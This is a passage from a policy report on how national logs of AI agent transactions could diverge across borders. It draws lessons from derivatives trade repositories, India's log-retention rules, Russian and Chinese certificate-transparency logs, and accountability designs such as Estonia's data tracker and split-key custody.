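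The logs also use different definitions. The cloud company's customer is the deployer, so the company names the deployer as the principal and may not know that Jonas exists. The $0.02 in its log is the price of the computing, and the company may have no record of the price of the rug.

Exemptions could leave further gaps. If the United States exempted companies that only rent out servers, and Singapore exempted payments under 1,000 Singapore dollars, the purchase would appear only in the German and Indian logs. Someone who found nothing in the Singaporean log couldn't tell whether the payment was exempt, the firm had failed to report it, or it had never happened.

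The logs could also start to differ after the purchase. If German law let Jonas have his name erased and Indian law didn't, the German operator would remove the text and leave a hash, while "J. Vogt" stayed in the Indian log.

Countries might try to protect privacy by comparing hashes of log entries instead of the readable entries. This works only if both logs record a field in exactly the same way. "Jonas Vogt" and "J. Vogt" produce unrelated hashes, and so does the same payment recorded in euros in one log and rupees in the other. Officials would learn that the entries differed, but not whether the cause was fraud or a difference in how the logs recorded the same information.

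### How often four logs would agree

Suppose the countries solve all these problems and agree on the same five fields with the same definitions. Suppose also that each log records each field correctly 98 percent of the time and that errors are independent, so a mistake in one field or log doesn't make another more likely.

Two logs contain ten fields, and all ten are correct in 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, of cases. With four logs there are 20 fields, and the share falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. About a third of purchases like Jonas's would therefore have an error in at least one log. If agents made a million such purchases a day, officials would have to sort out about 332,000 of them. For all 20 fields to be correct 98 percent of the time, each field would have to be correct about 99.9 percent of the time.

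Real errors are often not independent. If the agent sent the same wrong price to all four companies, the logs would agree and all be wrong. The calculation also leaves out differences in definition, which usually matter more than typing errors. If one country records the price with tax and another without, the price field will differ in almost every taxed sale.

If each country requires its own log, each pair of countries that trade with each other would need a way to compare their records and a legal agreement to exchange them. With n logs there are up to n(n−1)/2 such pairs, so four countries could form six and the EU's 27 members could form 351. If all 27 used one format and one exchange, they would need only 27 connections.

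### Divergent histories

The rug arrives, and Jonas wants his money back. The German log shows that his agent cancelled the order at 00:05, six minutes before the shop accepted it. The Indian log shows no cancellation. Each log is internally consistent, but the two conflict on whether the agent cancelled the order.

Both operators can pass every technical test. The German operator can prove that the cancellation is in its log and that nobody has altered the entry since. The Indian operator can prove that nobody has deleted anything from its log. Neither proof involves the other log, so neither shows whether the shop received the cancellation.

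It's easier to catch one operator showing different versions of its log to different people. If it signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that it cheated. Two countries' logs hold different entries, so their roots always differ, even when nothing is wrong. A witness that countersigns the German root can confirm only that everyone sees the same German log.

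If Jonas sued, the court would first have to decide whether agent-7730's order and the shop's order 1046 were the same. It would then choose which country's contract law applied and decide whether a cancellation takes effect when the agent sends it or when the shop receives it. Depending on the answer, Jonas could lose even if both logs were accurate.

The court would also have to decide why the Indian log has a gap. The message might have been lost on the way, the shop might have concealed it, or Indian law might not require shops to report cancellations. The cloud company's records might show whether the message left its server. If no such record survived, the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

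In the worst case, both countries' laws require judges to presume that the national log is correct. If the logs conflicted over a sale, a German court could order a refund while an Indian court upheld the sale, even though both judges applied the law correctly. A legislature could reduce this risk by treating its log as ordinary evidence that other records can contradict.

### What happened with derivatives

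The G20 leaders wanted regulators to be able to spot risks building up across the derivatives market, but they didn't set up one global repository. Finextra's *FSB report explores aggregation of OTC trade repository data* says that 25 repositories were in operation or had been announced in 11 jurisdictions as of 2014. The FSB counted 20 in operation in September 2015. Each could choose its own data formats and require its own accounts and legal documents, so regulators had more work to do for each repository they wanted to search.

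Many countries' laws also prevented companies from sending complete reports abroad. Some of these laws protected personal data or bank clients' confidentiality. Others, called blocking statutes, restricted what companies could disclose about a transaction or the other party to it. In a few countries, regulators let companies mask their reports, which means hiding the other party's identity. A regulator can't use a masked report to work out who would lose money if a particular bank failed.

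The FSB's members agreed in 2015 to remove these barriers by June 2018, and all but three of the 25 largely did. Mexico still had a barrier that clients couldn't waive, and the position in Saudi Arabia and China was unclear. Five members still allowed masking, but it typically affected 5 percent of trades or fewer. Companies told the FSB they had trouble getting consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds, so some of the parties still hidden were probably states.

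By 2018, the law was often no longer the main obstacle to foreign access, but regulators used their new rights less than one might expect. Only a minority of the repositories that allowed foreign access reported that a foreign authority had direct access, and some said that none had started the process. One repository said it could connect a non-EU regulator within weeks of the necessary agreement.

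Regulators also had trouble combining the records. When the FSB compared the repositories' totals with other statistics in 2015, it found that the totals probably included some trades more than once. One cause was that companies had to report the same trade in several countries. Another was that when both parties reported a trade, the repositories often failed to match the two reports.

The EU's experience with derivatives shows that matching two parties' records is hard even under a single law. The EU requires both parties to a derivative trade to report it. A repository first pairs the two reports of the same trade, then checks whether their fields match. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives what was thought to be the first official matching rate since reporting began in 2014. Only 40 percent of reported swaps, a common type of derivative, matched properly.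 In 2020, about 47 percent of open derivatives, or some 20 million contracts, were unpaired, according to A-Team Insight. Separate national laws with different fields would probably have led to worse results.

### Common identifiers

Regulators' main remedy was a set of common identifiers. The ROC, a committee of more than 65 authorities from over 50 countries, began with identifiers for companies in 2012 and took on those for trades and products in 2020. An agent log would need something like all three:

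| Derivatives identifier | What it identifies | Equivalent for Jonas's rug |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier | A party to the trade | Numbers for the agent and for whoever is responsible for it |
| Unique Transaction Identifier | The trade | One number that all four companies record |
| Unique Product Identifier | The type of contract | A shared code for the type of purchase or action |

The American rule took effect in January 2024, more than 14 years after the G20's commitment, according to *Regulatory Use of Identifiers* by DSB, which issues the product codes. Australia and Singapore followed that October, Japan in April 2025 and Canada in July 2025, according to the timetable FF News reported. Saudi Arabia's rule dates from February 2026.

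Derivatives alone had about 1.2 million product codes in 2024, and the number was growing by more than 8,000 a week. Agents do far more varied things than traders, so a similar system for agents would need either a huge number of codes or very broad categories.

The EU's records improved quickly once its new rules took effect in 2024. The share of unpaired reports fell from about 30 percent in mid-2024 to between 10 and 12 percent at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. ESMA attributes the drop mainly to the new standard format, and also to the product codes.

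Enforcement helped too. ESMA asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 companies about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. A shared standard for agent logs would probably need similar follow-up, and it's unclear who would do this in countries without a common regulator.

The repair is still incomplete. The EU's repositories hold about 35 million records of open derivatives on an average day, and 10 to 12 percent of them, roughly 4 million, are unpaired. Paired reports may still differ in some fields, because these figures measure only whether the other party's report exists. When two companies in different countries report different numbers of trades, ESMA can't tell in advance which one is wrong, so regulators in both countries may have to investigate.

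Keeping all these records is expensive. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) estimates that companies spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on reporting under three overlapping EU laws. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey. ESMA concluded that the cost comes mainly from the design of the rules, including duplicate reports and the work of reconciling them, rather than from the amount of data. Companies would have the same problem if several countries each demanded their own report of Jonas's purchase.

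ESMA now wants companies to report each transaction once, in a form that serves all three laws. It estimates that this would cut annual costs by 22 to 24 percent. The new system could be in place in the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

In the meantime, ESMA would like more companies to let one party report for both. This would eliminate much of the reconciliation work but also remove the independent second report that can expose a mistake. Agent logs would involve the same trade-off.

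### Rules that keep logs in the country

India already has a rule about where companies keep their computer logs. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, which require companies, data centres, online services and government bodies to log all their computer systems and keep the logs for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". They must hand the logs over when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders them to. CERT-In cited India's sovereignty, but also the practical problem that companies sometimes couldn't supply the information it needed to investigate an incident.

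The directions don't mention AI agents, but they cover the Jaipur shop's web server if the shop is a company. The server's logs would probably show the order from Jonas's agent. The shop could delete those logs at the end of May 2027, so the rule, like the EU's six-month minimum, is little help in a slow dispute.

The government soon softened the rule. Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT-In Directions* (2022) reports that official guidance from May 2022 lets companies also store logs abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time. However, the law firm JSA (2022) notes that any provider with users in India must keep logs and records of financial transactions there.

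The guidance, CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), is explicitly not a legal document and doesn't change the law. A company that keeps its only copy of the logs abroad therefore risks breaking the rule about their location, which can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. According to the guidance, CERT-In will ask for information case by case rather than collect it continuously.

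The requirement seems to still be in force. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026) lists keeping 180 days of logs in India among companies' duties, although the list appears to concern critical infrastructure.

*CERT-In guidelines on cybersecurity*, by the Indian civil liberties group the Internet Freedom Foundation, criticises the rule as "soft data localisation", because companies have to keep a copy in India even if they can keep others elsewhere. It also warns that the logging duties might force out of India services that claim to keep no logs, such as the messaging app Signal. A similar rule for agents could leave Indians with fewer private agents.

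A rule that requires a local copy is much less harmful than one that forbids copies abroad. If all four countries in Jonas's case banned exports of log entries, there might be no court that could lawfully see the four entries together. India's softened rule requires companies to be able to produce their logs, wherever they store them, which meets most of a government's practical needs. But the rule fails when a foreign government forbids a company to hand its logs over, which is what a government worried about sovereignty fears most.

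India requires companies to synchronise their clocks with national time servers, but those with systems in several countries can use another accurate source if it doesn't deviate from Indian time (Internet Society, 2022). Countries could do the same for other fields in a log by agreeing on what an entry must contain and letting each company choose how to produce it.

### Recognising another country's agents

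Countries could avoid much of the trouble with derivatives if they agreed on identifiers before they built their logs. If Jonas's agent created one transaction number and passed it to all four companies, an investigator could find all the entries with one search in each log. The countries would also have to recognise each other's agent identifiers, so that agent-7730 referred to the same agent in Germany and India.

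China's May 2026 policy on agents calls for "mutual recognition of certification and testing results", in Geopolitechs' translation, which might let a developer avoid testing the same agent twice. The clause doesn't cover identities or mention foreign results. The policy also calls for China to take an active part in setting international standards.

Companies are doing some of that work. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese firms Huawei and Lenovo have joined an industry association set up by the Linux Foundation. The association is working on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and prove their authority. Geopolitechs warns that the United States and China could otherwise develop incompatible systems, and argues that they need at least a basic consensus on logging and traceability. Even if companies agree on a format for log entries, only governments can give a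 foreign court the right to read them.

Identifying agents will also be harder than identifying companies. A bank can use the same Legal Entity Identifier for years, but an agent may make 50 copies of itself for an afternoon. Countries would have to agree on whether the copies share a number. Otherwise, one country's log might list a single agent while another's lists 51.

Countries that each require their own log wouldn't have to merge them. *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (Lovegrove, 2014) summarises the Financial Stability Board's 2014 comparison of three ways to combine derivatives data. The first is a central database. The second is a logically centralised model, in which the data can stay in national repositories and a central index shows where to find it. In the third, each regulator collects the raw data for itself. The Board strongly preferred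 the first two. An index of agent transactions would let a German court find out that an Indian entry existed and ask for it, while India kept control of the entry.

If every log recorded a permanent number for Jonas, though, any government with access to the index could follow him across borders. Pairwise identifiers, like those Hadfield and colleagues propose, would prevent this but would also prevent investigators from linking the four entries. A better compromise might be to give each transaction a new number and seal the agent's permanent identifier unless a court orders its release. Investigators could then link the four entries about the rug without seeing what else Jonas had bought.

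## Have public logs already split along national borders?

Public logs of web certificates have begun to split along national borders, though most of the record is still shared. Some Russian certificates now go into separate logs because sanctions cut large organisations off from foreign issuers. Some Chinese certificates do too, because China has its own cryptographic standard. So far, some logs lack entries that others have, but the logs don't contradict each other.

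### One record for most of the web

Certificate authorities check who controls a website's address, then issue a certificate that the site uses to prove its identity. Each browser trusts a list of authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site, so a single careless or corrupt one could help someone impersonate Gmail. The main browsers therefore require authorities to put their certificates in Certificate Transparency's public logs, where a site's owner can look for certificates they never asked for. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to include the certificate, and browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from logs they recognise. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that 16 authorities mishandled a changeover between logs and issued certificates that some or all of these browsers rejected.

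Authorities everywhere want their certificates to work in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, so they use logs that these browsers accept. A Moscow bank's certificate could appear in the same log as Hillside Pharmacy's. The record was never quite complete, because log operators choose whose certificates to accept. In 2016 Google opened a separate log for authorities that browsers no longer trusted or didn't trust yet, as Smith (2016) announced in *Certificate Transparency for Untrusted CAs*.

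### Russia's state authority

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western certificate authorities such as DigiCert and Sectigo revoked the certificates of some Russian organisations or refused to issue new ones. In March, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development set up its own certificate authority. Böck (2022) reports in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* that users could either install the new authority's root certificate, the file that adds it to a device's trusted list, or switch to a Russian browser, Yandex or Atom.

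At first, Yandex's browser accepted the state's certificates only for sites on a public list. Yandex's *National certification authority certificates* explains that the browser instead requires an entry in a public log for certificates issued after 19 May 2022. Yandex keeps its own list of trusted logs for these certificates but follows Google's policy for those from other authorities.

Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* sensibly requires log operators to be independent of one another, never delete entries, and show everyone the same version. But Yandex measures the logs' reliability itself, reviews them at its own discretion, and can remove a log that breaks the rules at any time. Yandex makes the browser and decides which logs it accepts, and for now a state certificate needs a timestamp only from Yandex's own log. Yandex plans to require one from another log as well.

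### What the authority can do, and what the log can catch

The log is supposed to expose surveillance that the authority could make easier. Suppose Anna, who lives in Moscow, installs the state's root so that she can reach her bank in Chrome. Her browser will then accept the state's certificate for any site. If officials control the network between her and Gmail, they can redirect her to their own server, present a false certificate for Gmail and read her messages before passing them on.

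If the false certificate were in a public log, Google could notice that it had never requested that certificate. But Chrome doesn't normally require timestamps for certificates under roots that users have installed themselves, because many companies use such roots on their internal networks. So Anna might be safer from a false certificate in Yandex's browser than in Chrome, if Yandex runs its log honestly.

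In 2022 the American digital rights group EFF wrote that the authority could inspect users' traffic, whereas Yandex says that nobody can use the state's certificates to decrypt traffic. Antipov takes a position between these in *Нужно ли устанавливать сертификат Минцифры*, and it seems right. The root can't unlock recorded traffic, because modern connections use temporary keys that the authority never has. But it does make live interception possible when combined with control of the network.

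Russia probably has what it would need to intercept HTTPS traffic. Dirksen (2025), in *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception*, lists three requirements: control of the network, a certificate authority and a browser. Russian internet providers must install state equipment that can reroute traffic, and the ministry runs the certificate authority. Yandex's browser had over 22 percent of the Russian market, and a Russian consortium bought it in 2024. Dirksen assumes that the state therefore controls the browser, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

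Dirksen tested for interception by requesting 1,626,595 web addresses from one location in Russia and one in Germany, using both Yandex's browser and Chrome. Some sites' certificates differed by browser, which could indicate either interception or misconfigured sites. The test would probably miss interception by a careful government, since officials who wanted to read Anna's email would have no reason to show the false certificate to a researcher's software.

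Dirksen also considers certificate logs ineffective at detecting untrustworthy authorities. Under the Russian arrangement, for example, Yandex could sign a timestamp for a false certificate and never add the certificate to its log. Its browser would accept the certificate, and the public would not see it. Yandex might not do this willingly, but the Russian government could put a lot of pressure on it.

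### From 170 certificates to seven banks

Russia's state certificate authority had a slow start. In *Where .ru?*, Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022) studied 11.7 million Russian domain names. The state authority didn't submit its certificates to the public logs, so the researchers looked for them in daily scans of the internet, which had found only 170 by 15 May 2022. Other authorities had issued more than 800,000 certificates for Russian sites since the state authority began, though many of these may never have been used. The state's certificates covered about a third of the 107 sanctioned sites the researchers had identified.

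The data end four days before Yandex's logging rule began, so they show that the authority started outside the public logs but don't show whether it stayed outside them. Like Dirksen's test, the scans would miss a false certificate that officials showed only to Anna.

Sanctioned banks had an alternative for another four years in GlobalSign, a Japanese authority, until it began revoking Russian companies' certificates on 13 June 2026. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reports that the banks then moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority, which at first declined to revoke their certificates because it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". By late July HARICA had apparently revoked them anyway, and the banks moved to TrustAsia in China. By 3 August seven banks, including Sber and VTB, were using the state's certificates. T-Bank switched its older address, tinkoff.ru,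 but kept an American certificate for tbank.ru.

TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) reports that GlobalSign's Russian branch blamed new rules from the CA/Browser Forum, which sets industry standards for certificates. Antipov disputes this, because the Forum's public rules don't ban Russian sites. On this account, GlobalSign decided for itself how to comply with sanctions. The governments that imposed the sanctions probably weren't thinking about certificate logs.

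Foreign certificate authorities have continued to revoke Russian companies' certificates, with 10,974 revoked between July and mid-November, according to CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026). Kommersant's *Отзывы SSL-сертификатов распространились на сайты российских компаний в СНГ* (2026) counts 220 revocations between June and late November for Russian companies' sites under neighbouring countries' domains. It also reports that an Italian authority revoked the certificates for almost 20 addresses of Sber's Belarusian bank.

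Even so, the certificates of most Russian websites still appear in the shared public logs. In a June 2026 sample that Antipov cites, the American nonprofit Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to about 74 percent of .ru sites, and GlobalSign to about 13 percent. Let's Encrypt submits every certificate it issues to public logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. The split mainly affects organisations under sanctions, but these include some of the banks that Russians use most.

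The state certificate authority will soon be harder to avoid. From March 2027, a law signed on 26 June will let the government list browser developers that must include the state's root certificate. The FSB, Russia's security service, is to draw up the register, according to CNews' *ФСБ создаст реестр браузеров, обязанных устанавливать российские сертификаты безопасности* (2026). *Интернет по паспорту. В России создают государственную систему цифрового доверия* (Antipov, 2026) describes a draft decree that would require public bodies to use the state's certificates. Companies could join voluntarily, although the law also lets the government require the certificates in some cases, including in finance.

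Under the decree, the ministry would keep a register of the certificates it issued, and anyone could get the public information in it for free. This would help people check whether a certificate was still valid, but it couldn't replace an independent log, because the ministry could issue a false certificate for Gmail and leave it out of the register.

### Certificates inside apps

Yandex's logging rule covers its browser, but Russians also bank and shop in apps, which can have their own lists of trusted authorities. In *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, Tolley, Morse and Crandall examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found the state's certificates in 399 of them, or 28.6 percent. Popular apps were much more likely to contain them. Among the 100 most downloaded apps, those with the certificates accounted for 81.4 percent of downloads.

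All 27 apps in the sample that had Yandex package names contained the certificates. In 81 apps from various developers, the certificate file had the same name and location, which suggests that many developers got it as part of a shared software component. Some developers may not have known it was there.

If an app uses one of these certificates, the state's authority can vouch for the servers the app connects to, even if the phone's owner never installed the root. But Tolley and colleagues inspected the apps' files without running them, so they couldn't tell how many apps use the certificates. They found no proof of interception, and they didn't measure whether the apps require a timestamp from a log. Any app that trusts the state's authority without requiring a timestamp could accept a false certificate that no public log contains.

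In October 2026 an association of Russian banks asked the ministry to require that the root be installed automatically when people install or update mobile apps, according to CNews' *Банкиры требуют предустанавливать на смартфоны российские сертификаты безопасности вместе с банковскими приложениями* (2026). This would spare customers a confusing step, but it would also remove Anna's chance to decide whether to trust the authority.

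### China's SM2 logs

China has separate logs for a more technical reason. The international logs don't support SM2, a Chinese national standard for cryptography, including digital signatures. On 30 September 2022 ZoTrus, a company in Shenzhen, launched three logs that accept only SM2 certificates. ZoTrus (2022) says it adapted Google's open-source log software. Two logs ran on servers in Guangzhou and the third on Amazon's servers in Singapore.

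ZoTrus's logs serve certificate authorities that its own browser trusts. ZoTrus also issues SM2 certificates, so it has more control over its small system than Yandex has over Russia's, where the ministry issues the certificates.

ZoTrus invited other companies to run logs and asked China's cryptography regulator to build a national one, because the system works better with several logs. ZoTrus is right that one operator isn't enough, but a state log would be a weak check on certificates the state itself wanted issued, so independent operators would be more useful.

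In November 2024, ZoTrus' *List of the ZT Browser trusted SM2 certificate transparency log system* still included only three logs in active use. Nobody appears to have independently measured how many websites use them, so China's split could be very small. A Chinese site that wanted visitors who use Chrome would probably also need an ordinary certificate, which would appear in the international logs.

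### Who decides which authorities to trust

In 2019 Kazakhstan told people to install a government root certificate that allowed it to read their encrypted traffic. Three foreign browser makers, Apple, Google and Mozilla, blocked the certificate, even for people who had installed it.

Browser makers have been more lenient with Russia's root. No major browser trusts it by default, but users can still add it. Blocking it would be harder to justify than blocking Kazakhstan's, because researchers haven't shown that Russia has used the root for interception, and many people now need it to reach their bank's website. A block might also backfire by driving them to Yandex's browser.

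In the EU, the dispute was about how much of this power browser makers should have. Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, the EU's law on digital identity, requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that member states have approved. These certificates identify the person or company behind a website, and supporters thought this would protect users. EFF objected in 2022 that the proposal would force browsers to accept government authorities with no way to challenge them, and security researchers also raised objections with EU policymakers. Critics later warned that browsers might lose the right to demand log timestamps for these certificates.

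The final regulation, which the EU adopted in 2024, still requires browsers to recognise the certificates but lets them take precautions against particular ones if they have substantiated security concerns. Its preamble also leaves browsers free to choose how they authenticate websites' addresses and encrypt traffic, so they can probably still require logging. The dispute hasn't produced a separate European record.

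### How a log of agents could split

A log of agent activity could split for the same reasons. If the United States sanctioned the Singaporean firm that converted Jonas's euros into rupees, the operator of an American log might stop accepting the firm's entries, as GlobalSign refused Russian customers. Different cryptographic standards could make entries harder to verify even between friendly countries. If India's log used a national signature algorithm that German software didn't support, a German court would need special software to check whether an entry was authentic.

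Control of the software that checks the logs may matter most. Browser makers got nearly all certificates logged without a law, by rejecting those that weren't. Large shopping sites could similarly refuse any agent whose order lacked a receipt from an approved log. The companies that wrote the checkout software would then decide which countries' logs counted, and a government that disliked their choices might promote its own software.

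The comparison with certificates is limited because most of what agents do is private. Websites show their certificates to every visitor, so Jonker and colleagues could find the Russian state's certificates without a log. An internet scan could not find a private transaction such as Ruth's order of sertraline.

A certificate log is also easier to protect from any one government, because an authority can send the same certificate to logs in several countries without anyone losing privacy. If Ruth's deployer sent readable entries to logs in several countries, each of those countries would learn about her prescription.

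## Which designs would limit a government's control over the log?

Several designs would limit what a government could do with a log of agent activity alone or in secret, though no single one would prevent misuse. A public record of searches can expose officials who look people up without permission. If several bodies each hold part of the decryption key, none of them can read entries by itself. Foreign witnesses can catch a government that rewrites the log. Countries can also run a log jointly, or exchange proofs of what their own logs contain. These designs protect only entries that already exist, so a government could still leave out activity it wants to hide.

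### A public record of official searches

Police often need to keep a search secret during an investigation, so a public record can't simply list the people they looked up. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to publish evidence of each search without the name. It was designed for American court orders for data that companies hold. Judges often seal these orders, and Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge cited in the paper, found that courts forget many of them, so temporary seals become permanent.

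Suppose police want Ruth's November entries from her deployer. Three parties would post to a public append-only log:

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A hash of the order and the date its seal expires | That an order exists and, later, that the unsealed document is the original |
| Police | A hash of their request, with a proof | That the request matches a judge's order |
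| Deployer | A hash of the data it sent, with a proof | That it sent only what the order covered |

A random number in each hash stops anyone from finding Ruth by guessing names. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The police can prove that the identifier in their request matches the one in a particular order. If that would reveal too much, they can prove that it matches the one in one of 1,000 recent orders without showing which. The deployer checks the judge's signature and looks for the police's entry before it hands anything over. When the seal expires, a journalist can ask for the order and check its hash.

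Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused in 2016 of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their design, a forged order would have had no matching entry from a judge.

The proofs take little computation. In tests on one 16-core computer, a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and at most about a third of a second to check. However, the tested proofs only matched identifiers such as email addresses, and a proof that the deployer sent nothing beyond the order would be more complicated.

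Courts could also publish totals, such as the number of orders for one company's data, without any judge disclosing their own number. Each judge splits the number into random parts that add up to it. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued four, and three higher courts do the adding:

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | 31 | −76 | 7 |
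| Second judge | −18 | 60 | −38 | 4 |
| Sum | 34 | 91 | −114 | 11 |

Each higher court sees only its own column, and real systems choose the parts so that one column reveals nothing about either judge. Frankle and colleagues gave this job to the 12 federal appeals courts. In a simulation, the courts' servers added up figures from 1,000 judges, roughly the whole federal judiciary, in under 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had issued more than a given number of orders took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

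The design relies on judges to post every order, and on the police and the company to watch each other. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that if the police and the company collude, they can avoid posting anything. A judge might notice later if the police used the data in court, but that doesn't help people the police watch but never charge.

A government-run log makes this problem worse, because the police and the log's operator both belong to the state. The design therefore suits a company-held log better, unless a body independent of the police runs the state's log and posts an entry for every search. MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where some of the work took place, quoted Smith's hope that court administrators would embrace the idea, but they don't appear to have adopted it.

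### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia already uses a simpler system. Since 2017, people have been able to log in to the state portal and see which agencies have viewed their data. The tracker covers 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), and agencies join voluntarily. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, credits it with helping to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. It has also exposed illegal automatic queries by state information systems. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes how these could appear as queries from doctors people hadn't visited in some time.

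*Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu outline for a research project, says the tracker's entries may not show people which fields someone viewed, which employee made the query, or why. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), RmIT, the finance ministry's IT centre, wanted the tracker to cover more than the queries that agencies send over X-Road.

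The tracker also doesn't cover databases that aren't connected to it. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit used the state's enforcement register to get people's bank statements without an adequate legal basis. According to a document from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, the register passed queries to banks without storing the content of the queries, and people couldn't see who had asked about them. An inspection uncovered the problem, and Pakosta suspended the unit's access in the summer of 2025.

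Her ministry then pressed more powerful agencies to connect to the tracker. Investigators had to connect by 1 October 2026 to keep using the register. The tax authority and the bailiffs did, but the police and the Internal Security Service didn't. On 22 October the ministry asked the register's operator to cut them off (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026)). The head of the security service, Margo Palloson, replied that the law doesn't require the tracker for security work and asked for access to be restored for that work (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026)). So one part of a government can discipline another, at least for ordinary police work.

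In November the government approved a bill that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those that the police and the security service use. People under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended. The July draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), would require most databases on X-Road to join from January 2028. It exempts databases that don't contain Estonian personal identity codes and those that exist to carry out international agreements.

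The draft's weakest point is that the agency making a search would also file the log entry about it. *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026), a letter from the health insurance fund Tervisekassa about an earlier version, points out that in the fund's own practice the database being searched files the entry instead. If a police officer looked up Daniel's union payments without permission, the draft would leave it to the police to record the search. If the database filed the entry, the officer would need help from a second organisation to hide the search.

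The draft lets the database file an entry too, but doesn't require it, and the database can't publish the entry if the police have restricted Daniel's right to know. Requiring both sides to file would be better, because if one side didn't report, the other's report would have no match, as in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The police could also post a hash of each restricted search on the day they made it, as in Frankle and colleagues' design. The public would then know how many searches were still hidden and could notice if some stayed hidden for years.

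The tracker could soon show Estonians who has looked up their AI agents. Estonia's planned agent codes would link each agent to a person in a shared register, which authorities could use to check whom an agent was acting for (Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026)). If the register used X-Road, the draft would probably require it to join the tracker.

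### Splitting the key

The tracker reveals a search after it has happened, whereas split custody can prevent one. Under split custody, deployers encrypt their entries before sending them to the state, and several bodies each hold a share of the decryption key.

Suppose that a regulator, a court and an independent data protection office hold the shares, and that any two of them can open Ruth's entries. The usual method hides the key in a straight line. Take a key of 17 and the line y = 17 + 5x:

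- The regulator gets the point (1, 22).
- The court gets the point (2, 27).
- The data protection office gets the point (3, 32).

Two points determine a line. If the regulator and the court combine their points, they can calculate that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 22 − 5 = 17, which is the key. The regulator alone has only one point, and lines in every direction pass through it. Real keys are very large numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

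Anyone who combines two shares has the whole key and can open every entry encrypted with it. Deployers could limit how much one key opens by encrypting each entry with a separate key. Or each holder can do part of the decryption, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

Split custody improves on escrow with a private firm, where one court order to one company could open the whole log. But it only works if the holders are independent. Suppose any two of three holders can open the log, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two agree is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. If the president appoints the heads of both the regulator and the data protection office, and the two always act together, the chance is at least 10 percent.

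An emergency law could defeat the scheme. Parliament could order the data protection office to give its share to the interior ministry. The ministry could then open the log with the regulator's help, legally and without breaking the encryption.

A country could limit its own government's access to the log by giving a foreign body one share of the decryption key and requiring that share for every decryption. The country's parliament couldn't compel the foreign body to cooperate, but that body could block a legitimate investigation, or lose its share and make the whole log unreadable. The design would also protect only past entries, because an emergency law could require deployers to send new ones unencrypted.

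Split custody would also make it harder for a regulator to search for suspicious patterns across companies.

*Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network, combines shared control with a public record. A consortium can identify a user on request. After a fixed delay, its ledger publishes each request, the reasons for it and whether it succeeded, but not the user's identity. An agent log could do the same, so the public would eventually learn how often the parties sharing control had agreed to open entries. People would notice a jump from 40 a year to 40,000, even if every request was legal.

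### Witnesses in other countries

An operator that can't read an encrypted entry can still delete it. Witnesses in several countries can prevent this by countersigning each new root. A witness in Japan would receive only the root and a short proof that the new version of the log extends the old one, so it would learn nothing about Ruth's prescription.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a way for thousands of witnesses to cosign a log's root. The operator sends the root down a tree of witnesses. Each witness checks it and contributes part of a signature, and the witnesses combine these parts as they pass them back up the tree. The result is one signature of about 100 bytes, plus a note of which witnesses were offline. A court can check the signature without contacting any of the witnesses.

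In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds, and Syta and colleagues tested groups of up to 33,000. Collecting separate signatures instead became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. They also added the method to a Certificate Transparency log server by changing only 315 lines of code.

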